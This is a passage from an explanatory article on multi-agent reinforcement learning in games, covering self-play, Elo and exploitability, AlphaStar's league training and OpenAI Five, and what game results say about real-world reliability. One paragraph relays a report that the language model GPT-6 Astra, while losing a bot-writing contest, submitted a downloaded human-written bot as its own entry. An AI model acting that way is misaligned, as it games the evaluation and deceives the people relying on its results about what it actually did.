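# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in complex games, and what it says about reliability in the real world

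## How agents learn by playing each other, and what reliability means

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning involves a single agent, whereas in MARL all the agents adjust at once, and the actions that earn one agent more reward depend on what the others are doing. The field therefore draws heavily on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on other parties' decisions.

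The best-known results of multi-agent reinforcement learning come from games. Programs that learned mostly by playing copies of themselves have beaten strong human players at Go, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego. Similar methods have since been used to drive cars, fly drones and aircraft, control football-playing robots and set speed limits on an American interstate highway. A program can lose one game of Go in a hundred and still be superhuman, but a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred is useless. Whether a record in games or simulators is evidence about rare failures on a road depends on exactly what the tests measured, and describing that requires some terms.

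### Markov games

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) gives the general version, in which each agent may observe only part of the state. The game has a set of agents and a set of states, where a state is a full description of the world at one instant. Each agent has its own actions, observations and reward function. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. For example, two cars merging into one lane form a small Markov game. The state is both cars' positions and speeds and the grip of the road. Each car observes whatever its sensors pick up, its actions are steering and braking, and its reward might be a point for each metre of progress and a large penalty for a collision.

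At each time step, every agent receives an observation and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and each agent gets a reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, which is now nearly always a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The expected return is an average over many runs, so training can raise it while making one run in ten thousand much worse.

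A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. It is fully cooperative if all agents receive the same reward. Traffic mixes the two, since drivers compete for gaps but everyone involved in a crash loses.

### Several learners at once

A single learner usually faces a fixed problem, but when several agents learn at once, each agent's problem changes as the others change their behavior. A policy for merging into traffic that works among cautious drivers stops working when those drivers learn to be bold, and earlier experience no longer describes how they drive. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it removes the convergence guarantees that some single-agent methods have. Assigning credit is a separate problem. When a team of five wins and each member receives the same reward, the reward does not distinguish the player who won the match from one who wandered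 around in a corner, so the learning algorithm reinforces what both did.

Hidden information also makes the search larger. An agent that sees only part of the state has to act on its memory of past observations, and the number of possible memories grows exponentially with the number of steps. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) gives a formula for the number of possible policies in teams with a shared reward. By this formula, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, policies for a task of five steps. A team of two such agents has about 18 billion billion. In the worst case, the time needed to find the best joint policy grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential. Practical algorithms instead improve a policy by small adjustments and stop when it no longer improves or the computing budget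 runs out, usually with no proof that the result is near the best.

The common remedy for some of this is centralized training with decentralized execution. Most training happens in a simulator that holds the full state, so the learning algorithm can use it. In one widespread version, each agent has a policy, which takes only that agent's observations as input, and a critic, a second network that estimates the return from the current situation. The critic's input can include everything in the simulator, even the other agents' actions. If an action leads to a better result than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely. After training, the engineers discard the critic and each agent acts on its own observations. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes MAPPO as the multi-agent form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular training algorithm that changes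 a policy in small, limited steps.

The critic steadies learning and helps divide credit among the agents, but it gives an agent no extra information when it acts. The scheme also requires collecting every agent's data. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), that may be infeasible in fully distributed systems or where privacy matters.

### Self-play and its circles

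A learner needs opponents, and good human players are scarce and slow. Self-play makes opponents out of the learner itself. The basic version runs like this:

1. Start with a policy that acts more or less at random.
2. Freeze a copy of it as the opponent.
3. Play many games against the copy, and after each batch adjust the policy so that actions that led to wins become more likely.
4. Replace the frozen copy with the improved policy and go back to step 3.

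In self-play, the opponent improves as fast as the learner. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains that this helps because a learner facing a much weaker opponent wins whatever it does, so small changes in its play make no measurable difference and learning stalls. But the paper points out that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that if version 10 of an agent beats version 9, it should beat versions 1 to 8 too.

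Rock-paper-scissors shows that a policy can beat its predecessor without becoming a stronger player overall. If the starting policy always plays rock, the best reply is always paper, so the first round of training produces a policy that always plays paper. The second round produces one that always plays scissors, and the third returns to rock. Each new policy wins 100% of its games against the previous one, yet after three rounds the learner is back where it began. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, every one of these policies averages zero against a player who picks moves at random.

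One solution is to keep old versions of the learner. In fictitious self-play, the learner trains against a random draw from all its predecessors. In rock-paper-scissors, if the history is one rock and one paper, its best reply is paper again. Once paper outnumbers rock by more than two to one, the best reply becomes scissors, and over many rounds each move's share of the history approaches a third. This even mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. No opponent can beat it on average. League training, DeepMind's method for StarCraft II, goes further by maintaining a population of opponents, some of which train only to find weaknesses in the others.

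How much this matters depends on the game. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the two-player zero-sum games they study split into a transitive part, where a single rating describes each player, and a cyclic part, where losses to some opponents cancel wins against others. Most games have both parts.

### What the scores leave out

The simplest score is the win rate, the share of games won against some set of opponents. How informative it is depends on which opponents are in the set. A policy can win 99% of its games against a hundred similar players and still lose consistently to an unusual one.

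The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, condenses results against many opponents into one number per player. In the form that Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, use, the predicted probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A 200-point lead gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. The rating system works backwards from results, adjusting the ratings until the predictions fit as well as they can. Only differences count: adding 1,000 points to every player changes no prediction.

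Elo gives each player a single number, which cannot represent a cycle. If three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively meet equally often, they all get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% win rate for matches whose results are certain. Elo can also be badly wrong without a cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. Ratings that fit the two close match-ups would put A about 49 points above C, which predicts that A beats C in only 57% of games. Adding near-copies of one player to the pool increases the prediction error. However, Elo ranks agents well. Lanctot and colleagues compared ranking methods on synthetic data and on agents that play Atari games, and found Elo consistently dependable, though a newer method did better on the Atari data. Elo is a fair guide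 to which agents do better against the usual opponents, but it does not measure how a policy would do against the hardest opponent it might meet.

Exploitability is how much a policy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 points a game to someone who always plays paper. A player who chooses each move a third of the time loses nothing on average to any opponent, so the first player's exploitability is 0.25.

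In large games nobody can compute this exactly, because it means searching the whole tree of possible play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts the size of Go at roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, and approximates the calculation by freezing one player's policy. The frozen player becomes part of the environment, so an ordinary single-agent algorithm can learn to beat it. The result is an adversarial policy, which makes a particular opponent fail and need not play well against anybody else. An attacker's failure is weak evidence of safety, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

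Match results can miss most of this kind of weakness. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm to train an agent for Leduc poker, a miniature poker game. The agent lost 0.72 points a game to an opponent built with CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium play. But they calculated its exact exploitability as 2.39 points a game, slightly worse than the 2.37 of a player who acts at random. Exploitability can also exaggerate a weakness. A strong chess program with one losing line is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that always resigns. The researchers suggest also considering how much training the attacker needs.

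In cooperative tasks, unfamiliar partners are a bigger problem than opponents. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and score 1 if they pass each other and 0 if they block each other. One training run may settle on keeping left and another on keeping right. Each robot scores 1 with its training partner, but if half of all runs choose each side, partners from different runs score only 0.5 on average. This average is the cross-play score, and the drop from 1 to 0.5 measures how much the agents depend on conventions specific to their training run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people, on the grounds that agents that fail with partners from other runs of the same method are unlikely to work well with humans.

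A high cross-play score may only show that runs of the same code resemble each other. To check part of this worry, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues trained 176 policies from 22 variants of one method for the cooperative game Yokai (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026). Among the 11 variants that played competently, partners from the same variant averaged 4.89 and partners from different variants averaged 4.85, a negligible difference. This is reassuring, but it covers only one game and one method, and all the partners were machines. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings hold with real people, and sets out a plan for a 100-person study to do so.

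### Reliability

None of these scores measures reliability, which is the rate of failure under stated conditions of use, such as failures per match, per kilometre or per flight hour. A reliability figure needs a definition of failure and a description of the conditions, because the rate can change when the conditions do. For example, we can't infer a car's crash rate in snow from its crash rate on dry motorways.

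*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looks at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control handle reliability. Engineers in those fields ask whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions, how it degrades when conditions change, whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. The paper applies these questions to language-model agents, but its consistency measure can be used for any agent. The measure averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest gets 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task gets 0, although both have an overall success rate of 50%. An operator can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but has to check everything the second one does.

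The severity of failures needs separate treatment. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still average well. Regulators in older industries set targets for catastrophic failures alone. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and a thousand hours without failure in a simulator is a millionth of that many hours. Rabanser and colleagues also found that, across 15 language models and two benchmarks, large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

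### From the simulator to the world

Conditions in use always differ somewhat from test conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy met in training and those it meets in use, such as new opponents, different weather or a changed rule. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on physical equipment. *World Models* (2026) divides its causes into visual ones, such as lighting, textures and sensor quirks, and dynamic ones, such as crude models of friction and contact or delays in real motors.

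The main countermeasure is domain randomization. Engineers vary the simulator's physics, maps or agents during training so that the policy learns to tolerate differences, in the hope that the real world falls within the range it has seen. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which a detector trained only on synthetic images, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, located real objects to about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. The same review describes a 2018 case in which randomizing the physics was not enough for a four-legged robot. The engineers first had to build a better model of its motors, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

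That case shows a limit of randomization, which varies the numbers inside a simulator but not its structure. If the physics engine treats every body as rigid, a policy can't learn about soft ground, whatever the friction coefficient. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that engineers must test real-world transfer directly, since success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee success in an untested environment.

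### Policy, method and confidence

"Transfer" from a game or simulator can refer to three separate things, and people often run them together.

A trained policy transfers if the same network works in a new setting, as when a robot walks on grass using weights learned in a simulator. A Go policy cannot transfer outside the game because its inputs are stones on a board.

The training method transfers if engineers can apply it to a new problem and get a good policy. They can use self-play, PPO and a centralized critic for a strategy game or a traffic merge, but they have to write a new reward function and build a new simulator. Games and physical tasks differ most in the simulator. A program that implements the rules of Go is the game itself, while a driving simulator is only a model of roads and drivers. Training reinforces whatever raises the return, including behavior that works only because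 of the model's errors.

Confidence transfers if test results in one setting justify a belief about the failure rate in another. A policy or a method can transfer without it. A policy trained in a simulator can work on a robot most days while its rate of serious failure remains unknown, and a method whose policies have won ten championships can still produce a bad policy for the next problem. To justify confidence in the new setting, one needs either enough use there to count failures, or a good argument that the test reproduced the situations in which failures happen, at close to their real frequency.

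## StarCraft II: training against a league of opponents

DeepMind, Google's AI lab, developed league training for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of the game's official online ladder. The main account is *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature*. The paper is useful well beyond StarCraft because it reports what happened when the engineers removed parts of the method.

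### The game

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, so both players act continuously instead of taking turns. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, fighting units and new technology. A player who loses every building loses the match. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. A match lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions.

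At each step AlphaStar has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions, because one action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before observing the game again. A player sees only what their own units can see and has to scout for the rest. Strategies also form many cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, because every type of army is weak against some other type.

Vinyals and colleagues use an example to explain why trial and error alone does badly in StarCraft II. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. When it first tries building aircraft, it uses them clumsily and loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To learn that aircraft are worth building, it would have to stumble on the right sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

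### Starting from human games

AlphaStar began by imitating people. The engineers trained a network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% to predict each action the human took. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. For each game, they also gave the network a summary of the player's strategy, made up of the first 20 buildings and units plus a list of everything that appeared later. This let one network learn many openings. The imitation network alone ranked above 84% of human players on the ladder.

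Reinforcement learning started from this network. The reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. The engineers added a penalty for departing from the imitation network's choices and, in some games, a bonus for following a strategy summary drawn from a human game. In the ladder matches, the agent received no summary and chose its own strategy.

During training, AlphaStar's critic also received the opponent's observations. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, this raised the trained agent's win rate from 22% to 82%.

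### The league

Twelve agents trained at the same time for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialized AI chips. From time to time the system froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. By the end the league had almost 900 players.

Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every opponent. Of their games, 35% were ordinary self-play, 50% were against frozen players from the whole league, and 15% were against old versions they could no longer beat and opponents that had exposed their weaknesses.

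Three more were main exploiters, which trained only to beat the current main agents. Once an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or ran out of time, the system froze a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network so that it would look for a different weakness. The remaining six were league exploiters, which looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Neither type of exploiter had to be a good all-round player. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares them to a friend who helps a player practise by attacking the flaws in their game rather than trying to beat everyone.

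The matchmaking rule decides which frozen opponents an agent meets. Fictitious self-play picks them all equally often, which wastes many games on players the agent always beats. AlphaStar used what the paper calls prioritized fictitious self-play. If agent A is learning, the probability that its next opponent is B is

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and f turns a win rate into a weight. The standard choice was f_hard(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. The alternative, f_var(x) = x(1 − x), favors opponents of about the agent's own strength. Main exploiters used it, as did main agents that were struggling, since an agent that loses every game learns little.

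Suppose an agent has three possible opponents and p is 2. The weights under f_hard are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.90, gives the shares in the fourth column.

| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Share of games, equal choice | Share under f_hard | Share under f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| Even | 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
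| Hard | 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The difference is larger in a big league. If an agent beats 899 of 900 frozen players in 95% of games but loses to the remaining one, an exploiter, in 90%, its average win rate is still 94.9%. Training for the average therefore puts almost no pressure on the agent to fix this weakness. When opponents are chosen with equal probability, the agent meets the exploiter in about one game in 900, compared with 26% of games under f_hard with p = 2. The f_hard rule therefore pushes training towards a good worst case against the players in the league, but it can't prepare the agent for a strategy that none of them has found.

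### What human data and the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by training smaller versions without it. These experiments used one map and only Protoss against Protoss, with much less training than the full run. The researchers scored the results with an Elo rating against a set of test agents. On this scale, a bot that never acts gets 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot gets 603.

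Without any human data, reinforcement learning reached an Elo rating of 149, well below the 418 of the "very easy" built-in bot. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network did slightly better, at 1,020. Adding the penalty for drifting away from human play raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. Human data therefore helped more as a continuing influence during training than as a starting point. As the paper acknowledges, this reliance on human data limits where engineers can reuse the method, because imitation needs many human demonstrations.

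All those versions trained with main agents only. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The paper's Elo formula uses e instead of the 10 used in chess, so the total gain of 284 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 67% against the version trained without exploiters. That is a solid improvement, but much smaller than the gain from human data.

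However, the rating understates how much the choice of opponents matters. In another comparison, plain self-play scored 1,519 and an even mix of self-play and prioritized matchmaking scored 1,540, which is nearly a tie. But the researchers also recorded each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it found hardest to beat. That was 46% for plain self-play and 71% for the mix. The self-play agent had forgotten how to beat some of its past versions, but this barely lowered its average rating.

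Results from the full league were similar. Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. They counted a cycle only when each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. Main exploiters did worse as training went on, so the main agents were becoming harder to exploit, at least for opponents with that amount of training. The main agents also beat a growing share of 17 agents trained separately to follow chosen strategies, such as an early rush. But all these opponents were machines that had learned from the same human replays.

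### TLO, MaNa and the argument about speed

An earlier version of AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018. It won all five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and all five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. TLO was not playing the race he plays professionally, and all ten games used one race and one map. When DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, MaNa played another game, against a prototype that had to use a camera view, and won. Newcomb (2019) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said AlphaStar's techniques could be useful for weather prediction and climate modeling.

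The ten wins started an argument about fairness. A human player sees a small overview map and only the on-screen part of the battlefield in detail. The December version could follow every visible area at once. Critics, including a journalist at Ars Technica, also objected that it gave commands directly through software, with a precision no one can match with a mouse. Its actions were capped, but it could save them up and use them in superhuman bursts during a fight. If a program wins because it controls each soldier perfectly, its victories are little evidence of good strategy.

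MaNa's win in a single game doesn't show how much the camera mattered. He had already played five games against AlphaStar, and the prototype was a different agent, so practice or a weaker opponent could also have helped him win.

DeepMind changed the conditions for the ladder matches after consulting professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. The agent now had to move a camera around the map, and each movement counted as an action. It could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind notes that one action can count as up to three on the game's own counter, because it can combine selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target. In addition to a reaction delay of about 110 milliseconds, the agent had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later.

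The measured speeds support the claim that this version of AlphaStar wasn't winning by fast clicking. Depending on the race, it averaged 183 to 211 effective actions per minute, against 165 to 205 for its human opponents. Its highest rates were 571 to 823, against 873 to 4,166 for the humans. A rate of 4,166 is 69 actions a second, which presumably came from something like holding down a key, so the 99.9th percentile is a fairer comparison. AlphaStar's was 487 to 655, and the humans' was 671 to 1,259.

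In small-scale tests, halving the permitted action rate barely changed the agent's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, while removing the cap lowered it to 1,392. The researchers suggest that an agent with unlimited speed spends its training on perfecting small fights and learns fewer strategies. The camera, however, lowered the win rate. An imitation network beat the elite bot in 87% of games with the camera and 96% without it.

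AlphaStar still played under somewhat different conditions from a person. It could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, and its aim was more accurate than a person's outside the camera view but less accurate inside it. It also received exact numbers that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again. TLO approved the conditions and said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not superhuman. His approval was informed but not independent, because he was by then a member of the team and an author of the paper.

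In DeepMind's own announcement, MaNa called the capped version's games compelling but added that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses."

### What the ladder rank measured

The main test took place on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which matches players of similar rating. AlphaStar played on the European server under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which opponent was the program. The final version played 30 games with each race.

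| Race | Games won | Rating | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level. About 90,000 active players were ranked on that server, and AlphaStar was above 99.8% of them, so about 180 ranked higher. David Churchill, a computer scientist who runs StarCraft tournaments for bots, said at the time that AlphaStar was not yet close to world champion level.

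Thirty games is a small sample. Under the ladder's formula, a player with a lead of d rating points wins with probability Φ(d/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a 200-point lead means winning about 64% of games. By this formula, a rating estimated from 30 games has a standard error of roughly 130 to 155 points, which is too large to say with confidence that the Terran agent was better than the Zerg one. But even if the Zerg rating was 260 points too high, that agent would still have been in about the top 0.5%, so the general conclusion holds.

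The rank is good evidence of how AlphaStar did in single games against strong players who had no reason to treat it differently from a human. Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions deliberately and say that the test does not directly measure how exploitable the agent was under repeated play. They stopped an earlier round of testing after 50 games because AlphaStar's anonymity had been compromised, and they spread the final games over several accounts to protect it.

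A person who meets an opponent once has about ten minutes to find a weakness and no chance to use it again. Someone who knew they were facing AlphaStar could study its replays, try odd strategies and repeat whatever worked. The professional player Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha pointed to a game that AlphaStar lost to an unorthodox army of only air units, which hints that this approach might have worked. But one loss doesn't establish a repeatable weakness, and DeepMind did not publish a test of the final agent against an adversarial policy, the kind of test researchers later ran on Go programs.

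The ladder matches also tested little distribution shift. Blizzard changed the set of maps a few weeks before the matches, and instead of retraining AlphaStar, the team had it play only on the four maps kept from the old set. This was within the rules, since human players can also exclude some maps, but the results don't show how AlphaStar would have coped with an unfamiliar map.

These results also don't measure a failure rate. AlphaStar lost 29 of its 90 final games, mostly because the matchmaking system finds opponents who are hard to beat. As a player's rating settles, their win rate moves towards 50%, whether they are a beginner or a champion. Drivers don't meet hazards matched to their skill, and the harm a failure causes doesn't depend on how other drivers would have done.

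### Real-time strategy agents since AlphaStar

Much of the later research on StarCraft uses short battles between small groups of units instead of whole matches. Several projects from 2026 use complete real-time strategy games, and they need far less hardware than the 384 chips DeepMind used.

The strongest result is in Generals.io, a simpler game in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's general without seeing most of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Straka and Schmid, describes an agent that reached first place on a ladder of more than 5,000 players with a modest computing budget. They used a standard training loop, without imitating human games or training against a population of opponents. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, an account of the project's development, reports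 199 wins and 70 losses against the top two human players, a 74% win rate. It also reports 260 billion steps of training, on a simulator that the project had made 10,000 times faster.

That record is in one way better evidence than AlphaStar's, because two excellent players had many games to look for weaknesses. It also suggests that some games of this kind don't require human data or a league. StarCraft II may still require them, because it has far more possible actions than Generals.io and also involves choosing races and technologies.

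A closer relative is *Pluto*, a bot for StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. According to its developer, a single network trained by self-play plays the whole game as all three races, and it runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The bot also records its wins and losses against each opponent and uses them to choose its opening in the next game, so it is designed for repeated play against the same opponent, which AlphaStar's test left out. The project page gives no win rates, so the bot's strength is hard to judge.

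Pluto has also been an opponent in StarSkirmish, a contest in which language models get an hour to write a Brood War bot. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) relays reports that GPT-6 Astra, which had been losing, downloaded a strong bot written by a human programmer in 2020 and used it in its own entry. The organizer, Kai McPheeters, removed the borrowed code, and GPT-6 Astra's entry finished with no wins and 1,000 losses. The contest tests how well language models write programs, not what self-play can learn, but without the organizer's check, GPT-6 Astra's result would have measured the human programmer's work.

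*Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) recounts a Reddit post of October 18, 2026, in which a developer who uses the name ToraxXx reported training an agent for Warcraft III, another Blizzard strategy game, on one desktop computer. According to the post, the agent won 90% of its games against the game's "insane" built-in AI, which sees the whole map and collects double income. During training, the developer's system kept adjusting the built-in AI's income so that the agent won about half its games. This has the same purpose as AlphaStar's f_var rule, which gives the most weight to opponents that the agent beats half the time.

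Voss contrasts the single desktop with the computing clusters behind AlphaStar, but the two agents were tested very differently. The Warcraft agent's 90% win rate was against a scripted opponent it had also trained against, and Voss gives no results against people. Beating a built-in bot can be a weak test. Before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar's imitation network won 96% of its Protoss games against StarCraft II's elite bot, yet about one in six ranked human players was still better.

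## Dota 2: self-play at scale and an open public test

While DeepMind was building its league for StarCraft II, OpenAI was training OpenAI Five, a team of agents for Dota 2, with simpler self-play and an enormous amount of computing. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. A few days later OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against it, and people who were free to try any strategy played more than 7,000 games.

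### The game and the five networks

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases at opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing enemies, including creeps, the weak computer-controlled soldiers that march out of both bases. They spend the gold on items that make them stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. A match lasts about 45 minutes.

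*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five worked. It chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a match. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, such as positions, health and items, and had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions on average, depending on the hero.

Five copies of a neural network with 159 million parameters, each with its own memory, controlled the five heroes. Dota 2 teammates share what they see, so all the copies received nearly the same input, plus a marker for the hero each one controlled. They also pooled part of their processed input. In some ways, the team was more like one player controlling five heroes than five people who have to guess each other's plans.

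OpenAI trained the network with PPO. In 80% of games the latest version played itself, and in the other 20% it played an older version. Each older version had a score that fell whenever the latest one beat it, and versions with higher scores were chosen more often. This kept difficult old opponents in use, much as AlphaStar's matchmaking did, but OpenAI Five had no exploiter agents trained to find its weaknesses. It also learned without human games, apart from some statistics on which items people buy.

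The engineers randomized the heroes' starting strength, their items and the line-ups, and compared this to domain randomization in robotics. Randomization also helped the network discover useful actions. Early versions of the network always lost when they attacked Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, so they learned to stay away. The engineers varied his health between zero and full, so that attacking him sometimes succeeded.

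### A reward shared among five players

A single reward at the end of a match gives little information about which of 20,000 steps mattered, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for things that players generally consider good. Winning was worth 5 points, each unit of gold was worth 0.006, and a hero lost 1 point for dying. Destroying an enemy barracks was worth 6, nominally more than winning, but every reward except the one for the result shrank by 40% every ten minutes, so after 30 minutes a barracks was worth 1.3. The system also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, which kept the game zero-sum.

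It remained to decide how much of a reward should go to the hero who earned it. OpenAI controlled this with a weight called team spirit, written τ. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero's final reward is

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose hero A dies holding off the enemy, which lets hero B collect 500 gold. If we count only these two events, A's reward is −1, B's is 500 × 0.006 = 3, and the other three heroes on the team get 0. The team average is 0.4.

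| Team spirit | Hero A, who dies | Hero B, who gets the gold | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.58 | 2.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The sacrifice helps the team, but training discourages A from making it unless τ is above about 0.71. As the last column shows, a high τ also rewards three heroes who contributed nothing for whatever they happened to be doing, which makes basic skills harder to learn. OpenAI started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 as the network improved. In small experiments, 0 worked best at the very start of training, but 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later on, but did not run that comparison.

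Smaller rewards are only a stand-in for winning. While debugging, a team member happened to find that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The researchers think training had missed this improvement because it barely changed the total of the smaller rewards. When they rewarded only wins and losses in another small experiment, the network still learned to beat a scripted bot consistently but needed much more practice.

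### Changing the network without starting again

Valve, the company behind Dota 2, regularly changes the game's rules, and OpenAI kept adding inputs and actions to its system. Retraining from scratch each time would have taken months, so the engineers altered the existing network while preserving its behavior as far as possible, a method they called surgery.

The simplest case is a new input. Suppose one unit in the network computes 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the engineers want to add x₃, the time until the next wave of creeps. They change the formula to 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0x₃. The output doesn't change, so no skill is lost, and further training can change the zero to a useful value. New actions needed more care. When the network suddenly took over the decision to pay for reviving a dead hero, it used the option badly, and training began to adapt its whole strategy to games full of this mistake. The engineers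 learned to introduce such changes in a few games at first, then gradually in all of them.

OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months, including one for a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with the world champions. Afterwards it trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of everything. Rerun took two months to train and about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five, and it won more than 98% of their games. Surgery had saved time during development, but it had left the network weaker than one trained from scratch. Rerun's results also show that the method could produce a much stronger network than the one that beat the world champions.

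By the championship match, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10²² operations (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). This counts only the updates to the network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. The rest went mainly on running the games and choosing actions. OpenAI (2019) put the network's experience at 45,000 years of Dota 2, collected at an average of 250 years a day. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) gives the hardware as 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips, but Berner and colleagues list between 480 and 1,536 graphics chips for the updates alone.

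### From two defeats to the world champions

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both its games in its first appearance at The International, Dota 2's annual world championship. It lost one to the professional team paiN Gaming and the other to a group of Chinese veterans. Earlier that month, it had won two games against a team of strong players, most of them former or current professionals. It lost the third game against that team after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it, OpenAI (2018) reported.

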